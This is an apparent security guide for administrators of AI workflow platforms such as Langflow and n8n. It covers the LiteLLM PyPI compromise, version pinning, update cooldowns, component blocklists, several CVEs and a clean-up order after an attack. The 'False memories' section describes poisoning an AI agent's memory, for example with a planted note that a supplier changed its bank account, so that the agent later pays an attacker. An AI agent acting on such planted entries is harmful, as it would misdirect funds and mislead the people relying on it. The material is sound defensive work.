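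FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company, which sells AI research agents, found the malware. An engineer was running an MCP plugin in Cursor, a code editor. The plugin depended on LiteLLM and fetched version 1.82.8 six minutes after the upload, according to the company's timeline. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and without that bug the engineer might not have noticed anything.

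The accounts disagree about how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the index and quarantined the package, so its figures are probably the best. A longer window is still safer when checking for exposure, and LiteLLM itself tells people to check everything they installed up to 16:00 UTC. As with the Postgres server, we can't tell the number of victims from the download count.

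LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, and the malicious versions had roughly 780. From this, PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installs did not pin a version and so took the newest one.

Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the maintainers had pinned its packages. To see who else pinning had protected, FutureSearch looked up the version rules of all 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a dependency.

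| Rule for LiteLLM | Packages | Allowed a malicious version |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 283 | Yes |
| Minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| Range that included 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 383 | Yes |
| Range that ended earlier | 74 | No |
| Exact pin to a safe version | 209 | No |

The first three groups make up 88% of the packages. Some users of these packages were still safe because they had a lock file, which records the exact version of every installed package, including those that other packages bring in.

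The attackers apparently got LiteLLM's publishing credentials through a floating reference too. Dholakia and Jaff explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the project's release system ran Trivy, a security scanner, without pinning its version. A compromised version of Trivy ran where it could read the credentials.

After the attack, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer release. Anyone who forgot about the pin missed version 1.83.7, which fixed the STDIO flaw that OX Security reported in April. But version 1.83.10 contained a breaking change that disrupted billing at FutureSearch, and the company paid for its customers' model use from 4 to 10 June.

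Version numbers did little to distinguish these releases. The range `litellm~=1.82.0` would have allowed both malicious versions but excluded the STDIO fix, while `litellm~=1.83.0` would have allowed the fix and the breaking change.

### What each rule lets through

Langflow documents several ways to pin LFX, the engine that runs exported flows. The table compares them with Squiz's floating default and with a waiting period, which makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age.

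| Rule | Security fix | Breaking change | Poisoned release |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lfx==1.13.0` | Stays out until someone edits the pin | Stays out | Stays out |
| `lfx~=1.13.0` | Arrives at the next install if it is in a 1.13 release | Stays out if the maintainers number it correctly | Arrives at the next install if the attacker numbers it 1.13.x |
| `lfx>=0.5` | Arrives at the next install | Arrives at the next install | Arrives at the next install |
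| Squiz's "current version" | Arrives on release | Arrives on release | Arrives on release |
| `lfx~=1.13.0` with a three-day wait | Arrives at least three days late, unless someone makes an exception | As for `lfx~=1.13.0`, but later | Stays out if the index removes it within three days |

Langflow recommends the range `lfx~=1.13.0` and promises that any 1.13 release of LFX will run any flow exported from a 1.13 release of Langflow. The range is therefore a good defence against honest mistakes, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who can choose any version number and will usually choose one that looks like a small bug fix.

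The code stored in HR's January flow works like an exact version pin that nobody chose, so neither a fix nor a poisoned release of the CSV Agent would reach the flow. A fixed or poisoned release of a library that the code imports still would.

### What pinning did in npm

Security guides often recommend exact pins. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, tested that advice on 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories that use npm. For five dates over about a year, they worked out what npm would have installed under each project's own version rules, and what would have changed if the project had pinned every package it listed. They then counted the floating references left anywhere among the project's dependencies, since a malicious release could enter through any of them.

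The average fell only from 432 to 428. A project can pin the packages it lists, but those packages bring in others under their own version rules. The median GitHub repository listed 11 packages and received another 150 through them. The average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.13 to 2.70, because the simulation assumed that nobody updated the pins.

The effect depended on the size of the project. If N is the total number of packages, the researchers' model gives approximately:

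ln(floating references with pins ÷ floating references without) = −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(N)

Pinning removes about 23% of the floating references in a project with 20 packages but adds about 6% in a project with 1,000. According to He and colleagues, the effect reverses at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub repositories had more than that. Pins can add floating references because npm installs several versions of a package when version rules conflict, and each version may bring in more packages.

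This result applies more to n8n than to Langflow. Python installers choose a single version of each package, so He and colleagues expect pins to help a little there, though conflicts would be harder to resolve. The study also counts opportunities for attack, not actual attacks. The LiteLLM figures don't contradict the result, because although an exact pin on LiteLLM kept the malicious versions out, FutureSearch's engineer received a malicious version through a plugin.

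For applications, He and colleagues recommend a lock file instead, since it also covers indirect dependencies. Only 44% of the GitHub repositories had one. A Langflow or n8n server is an application, so its administrator can use a lock file and update it on a schedule. Without scheduled updates, the server will accumulate unpatched flaws, just as it would with pinned versions.

### Waiting periods

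In November 2025, the developer William Woodruff argued that everyone should wait a few days before installing a new release, a practice he called a dependency cooldown. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025) summarises his argument that people usually spot a poisoned release within hours, so those who upgrade on release day are most at risk. *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that in eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined, the attackers' window of opportunity was less than a week.

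A much shorter wait might work nearly as well. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish a total of 41 malicious releases. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, as well as both LiteLLM versions. The code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours by default, which would have been about half an hour too short to keep out the first LiteLLM version.

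Both samples contain only attacks that somebody discovered. Malware that stays inactive for a month would get past a seven-day wait, and nobody knows how common it is.

Projects that delay updates usually wait seven days, though perhaps not for a very good reason. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had adopted a waiting period, and 64% of the default delays were seven days. Of the 92 adoptions with a known motive, 43 were responses to a warning from a security checker. One such checker, zizmor, flags delays shorter than seven days by default, which may partly explain the choice. GitHub has since given all Dependabot users a three-day wait for ordinary updates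 and none for security updates.

#### The free-rider objection

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that waiting to update works only because other people don't wait. Those people install the malicious release, attackers steal from them, and the package index removes the release before the cautious users' waiting period ends. If everyone waited three days, the attack might be discovered three days later.

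The LiteLLM case supports Paterson's argument. PyPI received 13 reports from worried users, and FutureSearch discovered the malware by running it. But when the same attackers poisoned telnyx, another Python package, PyPI's trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine after 3 hours 42 minutes. Researchers who scan new uploads can find malware without becoming victims, and a waiting period gives them time to do it. If everyone waited, the benefit would probably shrink but not disappear.

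Paterson would rather have the package index hold every new release for a few days, as the Linux distribution Debian does before a package enters its testing version. During the wait, the index could run scanners and notify the maintainers, who would learn about any release they hadn't made. Nobody would have to configure anything, and one careless `pip install` on a laptop couldn't bypass the wait. This seems better than setting a delay separately on millions of machines, but an administrator can't introduce it alone.

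Administrators who delay updates can help find problems in new releases instead of relying on others to do so. A company could delay updates on its real servers but install new releases immediately on an isolated test server with fake credentials, watch for unexpected network traffic, and report anything odd.

Waiting also prolongs exposure to known flaws, a drawback that Paterson's argument doesn't depend on. Attackers were using one Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure. A company that waited three days to install the fix would have been exposed for at least another 52 hours.

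### Malicious components for n8n

Pins and waiting periods are designed to protect against good packages that later turn bad. *n8mare on auth street* (Raj and Plate, January 2026) describes n8n components that were malicious from the start. n8n users can install community nodes, which are components that anyone may publish on npm. One malicious node posed as a Google Ads integration. Its form asked for the user's Google credentials, and when the workflow ran, the node sent them to the attacker.

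Community nodes run with the same access as n8n itself, and n8n decrypts the credentials they need and passes them to the nodes. Raj and Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, listed nine malicious packages. The two most popular had 3,498 and 3,150 downloads a week, although it isn't clear how many n8n servers installed them. In June, OSV's *MAL-2026-6071* (2026) recorded another malicious package, which searched for cloud credentials.

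Pinning the fake Google Ads component to an exact version would have kept the malware in place. A short delay might also have failed, because one of the packages apparently dates from 9 January and was still on npm on 13 January. Someone has to decide before the first install whether to trust the publisher. That would not have been hard in this case, because the package had a name of random letters and no description.

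Even a careful review can miss malicious code that is published later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a harmless script listed a package without a version. The script could pass review, and its author could then publish malware under that package name. Reviewers should therefore ask for pinned dependencies as well as readable code.

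### Checking that a fix is genuine

An urgent fix skips the waiting period, so an attacker has a reason to pass off a malicious release as one. The administrator needs some evidence that the maintainers published any release presented as urgent.

Some releases come with an attestation, a signed record that the project's usual automated system built them. pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, has an optional rule that refuses a release if it has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. When Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on the 1,000 most popular npm packages, it blocked 16, 14 of them because of semver 6.3.1, a genuine security fix that its maintainers had published by hand for people on an older version.

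The rule also misses most attacks, because only 17.5% of the attacked packages in a survey of npm advisories had earlier evidence to compare with. Among the reconstructed attacks, the rule flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have used their access to add the missing evidence to 15 of them. A missing attestation is therefore worth investigating, but it is a poor reason to reject a fix automatically.

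A simpler check would have caught the LiteLLM attack. Each genuine release had a matching tag in the project's GitHub repository, and the two malicious ones had none. For an urgent fix, the administrator can check that:

- the maintainers' advisory names this exact version;
- the repository has a matching tag, and the change there plausibly repairs the flaw;
- the downloaded file has the same hash as the one the maintainers or the index list;
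- a second source, such as a security company that has tested the fix, agrees.

The last check matters because attackers may control the maintainers' accounts. When people reported the LiteLLM malware on GitHub, someone using the owner's account closed the report as "not planned", and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

The lock file should record hashes as well as version numbers, because a version number doesn't identify a particular file. Until recently, an attacker with stolen credentials could have added a new file to an old PyPI release. Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, reports that PyPI now refuses new files once a release is 14 days old.

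### Separate rules for urgent fixes

An ordinary release can wait a week without much harm, and an urgent fix can't. A company could use these rules:

| Kind of release | Waiting period | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | Seven days | The administrator for the server; the owner for a flow |
| Security fix for a flaw that attackers can't currently reach | Three days | The same people |
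| Security fix for a flaw that attackers are using, or can reach in a public flow | None, after the checks above | The administrator, who tells the owners |
| New component from an unknown publisher | Seven days, plus a review | The administrator |

The lengths of these waits are judgement calls. Waiting three days rather than one allows for a weekend, but a company with many public flows might prefer shorter waits throughout.

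The exception for an urgent fix should name one version of one package. If the administrator turns off the waiting period for everything, every other package can update too, and one of those updates might be malicious. Asking for the "latest" version is also risky, because an attacker could publish a malicious version an hour after the real fix. PyPI's example sets the wait to zero for a single command and gives an exact version. The package manager for the programming language Elixir lifts the wait automatically when the installed version has a known flaw, which is convenient but lets in any newer release of that package.

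PyPI advises setting the waiting period for the whole machine rather than for one project, so that it also covers packages someone installs by hand. It also recommends using a vulnerability scanner during the wait, because otherwise nobody may notice that a fix is available.

If a poisoned release is installed anyway, the administrator can safely roll it back, unlike a security fix. But removing the malware doesn't recover what it stole, so the administrator also has to replace every credential on the machine.

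### Forcing an update into someone else's flow

An administrator can often change a flow without its owner's agreement, by upgrading an n8n server or by making a Langflow server run its own copy of every component. A Squiz feature updates every component in all of a customer's flows. The administrator still has to decide when to make these changes.

It is reasonable to base the choice on who a delay could harm. The old CSV Agent can give an attacker control of the whole server, so an HR manager who puts off the update also puts Finance's data at risk. In that case, the administrator should be able to force the fix after a short deadline, or immediately if attackers are already using the flaw. If a flaw can expose only the workflow owner's own harmless data, the owner should decide when to update.

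The administrator has no authority outside the server, so the parent company can't force changes to the flow that Finance exported to the subsidiary unless the two firms have agreed to this beforehand.

Forcing a fix has a price, which the administrator can estimate roughly. Suppose a server runs 40 affected flows, 10% of them will break, each takes two days to repair, and a broken flow costs the company $500 a day:

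40 × 0.10 × 2 × $500 = $4,000

If a takeover of the server would cost $200,000, forcing the fix is worthwhile when waiting for the owners would add more than a 2% chance of an attack ($4,000 ÷ $200,000). The added risk would almost certainly exceed 2% for a public flow with a flaw that attackers are using, but it might not for a private flow on a closed network.

This calculation assumes that a broken flow stops and somebody notices. At FutureSearch, the agent kept answering customers for days while the company paid for the customers' model use. A forced update could likewise make HR's assistant miscount employees without anyone noticing. The administrator should therefore run the owner's test questions immediately after forcing a fix. Owners should say in advance which flows are too important to change without them there to check the results.

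The team that forces the update should help repair what it breaks. Otherwise, the owners bear the whole burden of protecting everyone else on the server, and some of them may move their flows to a laptop or a private server where the administrator can't find them.

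## Protecting flows that cannot be updated yet

Some affected flows have to wait for an update, perhaps because the maintainers have not released a fix or the new component has failed the owner's tests. In the meantime, an administrator can make the flaw harder to reach or limit what an attacker gains from it. The table lists five measures, roughly from narrow to broad.

| Measure | What it stops | What it breaks | Copies on other servers |
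|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the component | The flawed code in every flow on the server | Every flow that contains the component | Not covered |
| Stop one flow | Attacks through that flow | The flow and any flow that calls it | Not covered |
| Remove public access | Direct attacks by strangers | Use by customers and other outsiders | Covered only behind the same proxy or firewall |
| Cut credentials and network access | Some theft of data and misuse of other systems | Anything else that needs the same credential or connection | Covered if they use a credential that its issuer has revoked |
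| Isolate the process | Spread from the flow to the rest of the server | Links to outside files and services | Not covered |

### Disabling a component in n8n

In February 2026, n8n disclosed CVE-2026-27498, a flaw that let someone with permission to edit flows run commands on the server. The attack combined git, a program that tracks changes to files, with a component called Read/Write Files from Disk. Versions 2.2.0 and 1.123.8 fix the flaw. OSV's *n8n has Arbitrary Command Execution via File Write and Git Operations* (2026) lists two temporary measures for people who can't upgrade immediately. They can let only fully trusted users edit flows, disable the file component with the `NODES_EXCLUDE` setting, or both.

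The setting holds a list of components that the server won't load. n8n's *Block specific nodes* gives an example that disables the file component and Execute Command, which runs system commands:

```
NODES_EXCLUDE: "[\"n8n-nodes-base.executeCommand\", \"n8n-nodes-base.readWriteFile\"]"
```

After a restart, nobody on that server can find or use either component. n8n also has node type policies, which block a component in chosen projects without a restart, but n8n describes `NODES_EXCLUDE` as the stronger option for components that must never run.

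n8n now blocks Execute Command by default, and an administrator can re-enable it by setting an empty block list. A new list therefore seems to replace the default one, so an administrator who enters only the file component would probably re-enable Execute Command by accident.

Flows that contain a disabled component stop working. In the n8n forum post *Cannot publish/activate workflow*, a user reported that after moving to version 2.2.3, they could not publish flows containing Execute Command, which was disabled. On Langdock, another platform for building AI workflows, a flow with a disabled code component fails only when it reaches that step. That can be worse, because the flow might charge a customer and then fail before it records the order.

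n8n warned that its two measures "do not fully remediate the risk" and were only for short-term use. It gave no reason, but one is easy to guess: the attack needed some way to write a file, and disabling one component leaves any others that can write files. The setting also applies to a single n8n installation. If the owner has exported the flow to a subsidiary, the administrator there has to make the same change.

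n8n can block some components everywhere. n8n's *Blocklist* describes a central list of community nodes that nobody can install, for instance because they are malicious. The list prevents new installations, so a server that already has the component probably keeps it.

### Disabling a component in Langflow

Langflow's *Catalog and model policy* describes a similar block in Langflow 1.13. A superuser sends the server a list of component types, and any attempt to save or run a flow containing one of them then fails. The block checks the type recorded in the flow, not the name on the screen, so it would catch a CSV Agent renamed "Budget helper". It would probably miss the same code pasted into a new custom component.

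Before blocking a component, the superuser can look up which flows contain it and warn their owners. As on n8n, a new blocklist replaces the old one, so an update that includes only the CSV Agent would unblock every other component on the old list.

Langflow keeps earlier versions of the list and lets a superuser restore one. Restoring a version from before the block would bring the flaw back if flows still held the January code. Each change can include a written reason, and putting the CVE number there might prevent this mistake. Anyone with superuser access could also remove the block, including an attacker on a server that logs in every visitor as a superuser.

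### Stopping a flow or closing it to outsiders

Stopping one flow leaves the others running, except those that call it. In the example of eight flows, stopping B would also break E and F, and G would lose a tool. Stopping one flow does not protect other affected flows on the same server, so it makes most sense when one flow is much more exposed than the rest.

Staff can still use a flow after public access is removed. Langflow's *API keys and authentication* tells administrators to turn off automatic login and put the server behind a reverse proxy, a gateway that receives requests first and can require people to sign in. Removing public access also protects against flaws unrelated to the component. According to IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation*, anyone who knew a public flow's address could retrieve the credentials saved in it without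 signing in or running the flow. Version 1.11.0 fixed this.

A proxy can also block one address on a server. CVE-2026-33497, the flaw that exposes Langflow's signing key, was in the code that serves profile pictures, and GitLab lists blocking their address as a workaround. The login screen would no longer show the pictures, which is a minor loss for users.

These measures don't stop text that arrives in a file. HR's flow isn't public, but recruitment agencies supply its spreadsheets. If the firm can't update either flow this week, it could take the support flow off the website today and ask HR to load only files its own staff made. Blocking the CSV Agent on the whole server would be safer, but Finance would lose its flow too.

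### Cutting credentials and isolating the process

Revoking a credential at the service that issued it is the only measure in the table that can block a copy outside the company's network. If Finance's exported flow still uses the parent company's database password, changing that password cuts off the subsidiary's copy. It also cuts off every other program that uses the password, which is a good reason to give each flow its own.

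Administrators should also keep secrets out of the server's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. IBM's *Langflow is affected by weaknesses in secret handling* describes a built-in component that let signed-in users read those variables, even on servers that blocked custom components. Langflow 1.11.0 fixed this flaw (CVE-2026-10128).

Network rules can limit a flow's connections to its model provider and the few systems it needs. An attacker then has fewer places to send stolen data, but could still hide it in a request to a permitted service or damage files on the server.

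Isolation means running the flow in a separate container or virtual machine. Langflow recommends this for any server that could run code written by a model, and the CSV Agent runs such code by design. The setting `LANGFLOW_SANDBOX_BACKEND` isolates only the Python Interpreter and a similar, older component. Other components run in the main server process, so the administrator should assume that the sandbox does not cover the CSV Agent.

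A container protects only what the administrator leaves outside it. MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026) describes a flaw in Ruflo, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. An attacker could run commands only inside a container, but could still read the keys for the company's AI providers and alter what the agents had learned. An isolated CSV Agent flow should therefore have its own limited credentials and no access to other departments' files.

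### Flaws in Langflow's code checks

Platform-level blocks can also have flaws. Langflow has an option to block custom components, which stops stored code from running, but attackers could bypass the checks it depends on in at least three ways.

IBM's *Policies Component Dynamic CodeInput Fields Bypass Custom Component Validation* describes CVE-2026-9135. Langflow checked a component's main code field, but the Policies component also stored Python in other fields, and the server ran that code unchecked. A check therefore has to cover every field whose contents can run. IBM fixed the flaw in version 1.10.1.

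IBM's *Flow Validation Bypass via Empty Component Type Field* (2026) explains that CVE-2026-7803 let components with no type skip Langflow's validation and still run their code. Version 1.10.1 blocks such components, and any check should likewise refuse what it can't identify.

CVE-2026-9201 came from comparing only part of each code hash. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* warns that an attacker could write malicious code whose shortened hash matched that of a trusted component. Version 1.11.0 contains the fix. Checks of this kind should compare whole hashes.

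Matching one particular hash of n bits takes about 2ⁿ attempts on average. At 48 bits, that is about 280 trillion attempts, or roughly four hours for a graphics card that makes 20 billion attempts a second. Matching any one of hundreds of trusted components would take far less time. No computer could match a full 256-bit hash. For this reason, a company's own flow registry should also store full hashes.

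These flaws matter most when someone is deliberately trying to run new code. They wouldn't accidentally make HR's old CSV Agent usable again, so the block is still a reasonable temporary measure against forgotten flows. Langflow calls the setting a beta feature that "should not be your only safeguard". IBM lists no workaround for any of the three flaws, so administrators who rely on the block need version 1.11.0 or later.

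### Why a fix does not undo an attack

A fix closes the way in. It doesn't recover stolen keys, and it usually leaves the attacker's changes to flows and memory in place.

#### Stolen keys

When someone signs in to Langflow, the server issues a token that contains the person's identity and an expiry time, signed with a secret key. Langflow's *JWT authentication* explains that the server can then accept the token without a database lookup. Access tokens last an hour by default, and the tokens that renew them last seven days. Waiting for existing tokens to expire wouldn't help after CVE-2026-33497, because an attacker with the key can sign new ones for any user, with any expiry time.

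CrowdSec recorded a burst of attempts to exploit this flaw that peaked on 28 August 2026 and had nearly stopped two days later. It suspects the attackers were collecting keys to use later, although it can't confirm that any attempt succeeded. The upgrade has to come before the key is replaced, because otherwise an attacker could steal the new key in the same way.

Replacing the signing key isn't enough either. Langflow also used it to encrypt saved credentials, and IBM's *Weak Cryptographic Key Derivation Exposed All Stored Credentials* (2026) reports that an attacker with the key could decrypt all of them offline. The attacker would also need the encrypted data, but by default Langflow's database is a file on the same server, and the profile-picture flaw could expose any file the server could open. In June, IBM said version 1.10.1 fixed the encryption weakness, but in August it listed much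 the same weakness in every release up to 1.10.3, so administrators need 1.11.0 or later. Even after the upgrade, a password that an attacker has already read still works until someone changes it at the service that issued it.

On n8n, the equivalent job is harder. n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* describes two keys. An administrator can click a button to replace the key that encrypts credentials, but n8n has no command to change the instance key, which protects the first key, on an existing database. If an attacker has the instance key, the administrator has to set up a new server and database, then move the flows and credentials across. Imported flows arrive unpublished, so their owners can check them before they run.

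#### Altered flows

An attacker who can edit flows can leave code in them, and upgrading a Langflow server that runs stored code won't remove what the attacker left. This risk was especially high with CVE-2026-9135 because, according to IBM, an attacker could combine it with another tool to put code into other users' flows.

Comparing each component's main code with a known release would miss code hidden in the Policies component's other fields, so the search has to include every field that can hold Python. An attacker may also be able to steal a flow's results without adding code, by changing the address where the flow sends them. The safest repair is to restore the flow from an export made before the attack and then apply the fix.

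#### False memories

Ruflo has a bridge that connects its agents to 233 tools, including one that runs commands. By default, the bridge accepted requests without a login. This flaw, CVE-2026-59726, received the maximum severity score of 10. Version 3.16.3 fixed it.

Mote quotes Ruflo's guidance in *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* that "a patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning". The poisoned entries are data, so they survive an update, as saved flows do. For example, an attacker could add an entry before the patch recording that a supplier has changed its bank account. A month after the patch, an agent could read the entry as something it had learned and pay the attacker.

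False entries in an agent's memory are hard to find. Mote, whose company sells security tests for AI systems, points out that the agent may have summarised a false entry or merged it with others, so investigators might never prove they had found everything. In that case Mote would prefer a clean rebuild, but accepts that companies can't rebuild every time they have doubts. According to Forkast, Noma, the security company that reported the flaw, recommends checking the memory, replacing the AI providers' credentials and rebuilding containers from a clean image.

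The case shows what an attacker could do, but CISA listed no known exploitation when MITRE published the record on 9 July.

Before version 1.11.0, Langflow's chat memory didn't check who owned a conversation, so a signed-in user could read other people's chat history (IBM tracks this as CVE-2026-9130). The function that saves messages lacked the same check, so a user could presumably add false messages to other people's conversations too.

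### An order for clean-up

The order matters because an attacker with a working key can change a repaired flow, and an altered flow can put false entries back into a repaired memory. After a suspected attack, an administrator can work through these steps:

1. Disconnect the server, and copy its logs, run history and database to storage that the attacker can't reach.
2. Revoke the old credentials at the services that issued them, but don't enter new ones yet.
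3. Build a new server from a clean image with the fixed version.
4. Create new signing and encryption keys, and remove any accounts or access keys that nobody recognises.
5. Restore or inspect every flow, and update its components.
6. Restore or inspect the agents' memory, along with any spreadsheets and databases that the flows could change.
7. Enter new credentials, test the flows, and return them to service, starting with the private ones.
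8. Delete old exports and backups when the investigation no longer needs them.

n8n puts replacing credentials near the end of its own procedure, after the move to the new server. That avoids some disruption when the administrator only fears that a key has leaked. After a likely theft, the old credentials should go first, even though flows on other servers may stop working.

Often nobody knows whether an attack took place. If outsiders could reach the server while it had the flaw, and the logs don't cover that whole period, the administrator should assume the keys were stolen. Replacing them might take a day, but a stolen key can stay useful for years. Wiping an agent's memory may destroy months of useful work, so it is reasonable to check the entries added while the server was exposed first, and wipe the memory if nobody can tell which of them are genuine. An agent that can move money or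 change records shouldn't run until someone has decided whether to wipe its memory.
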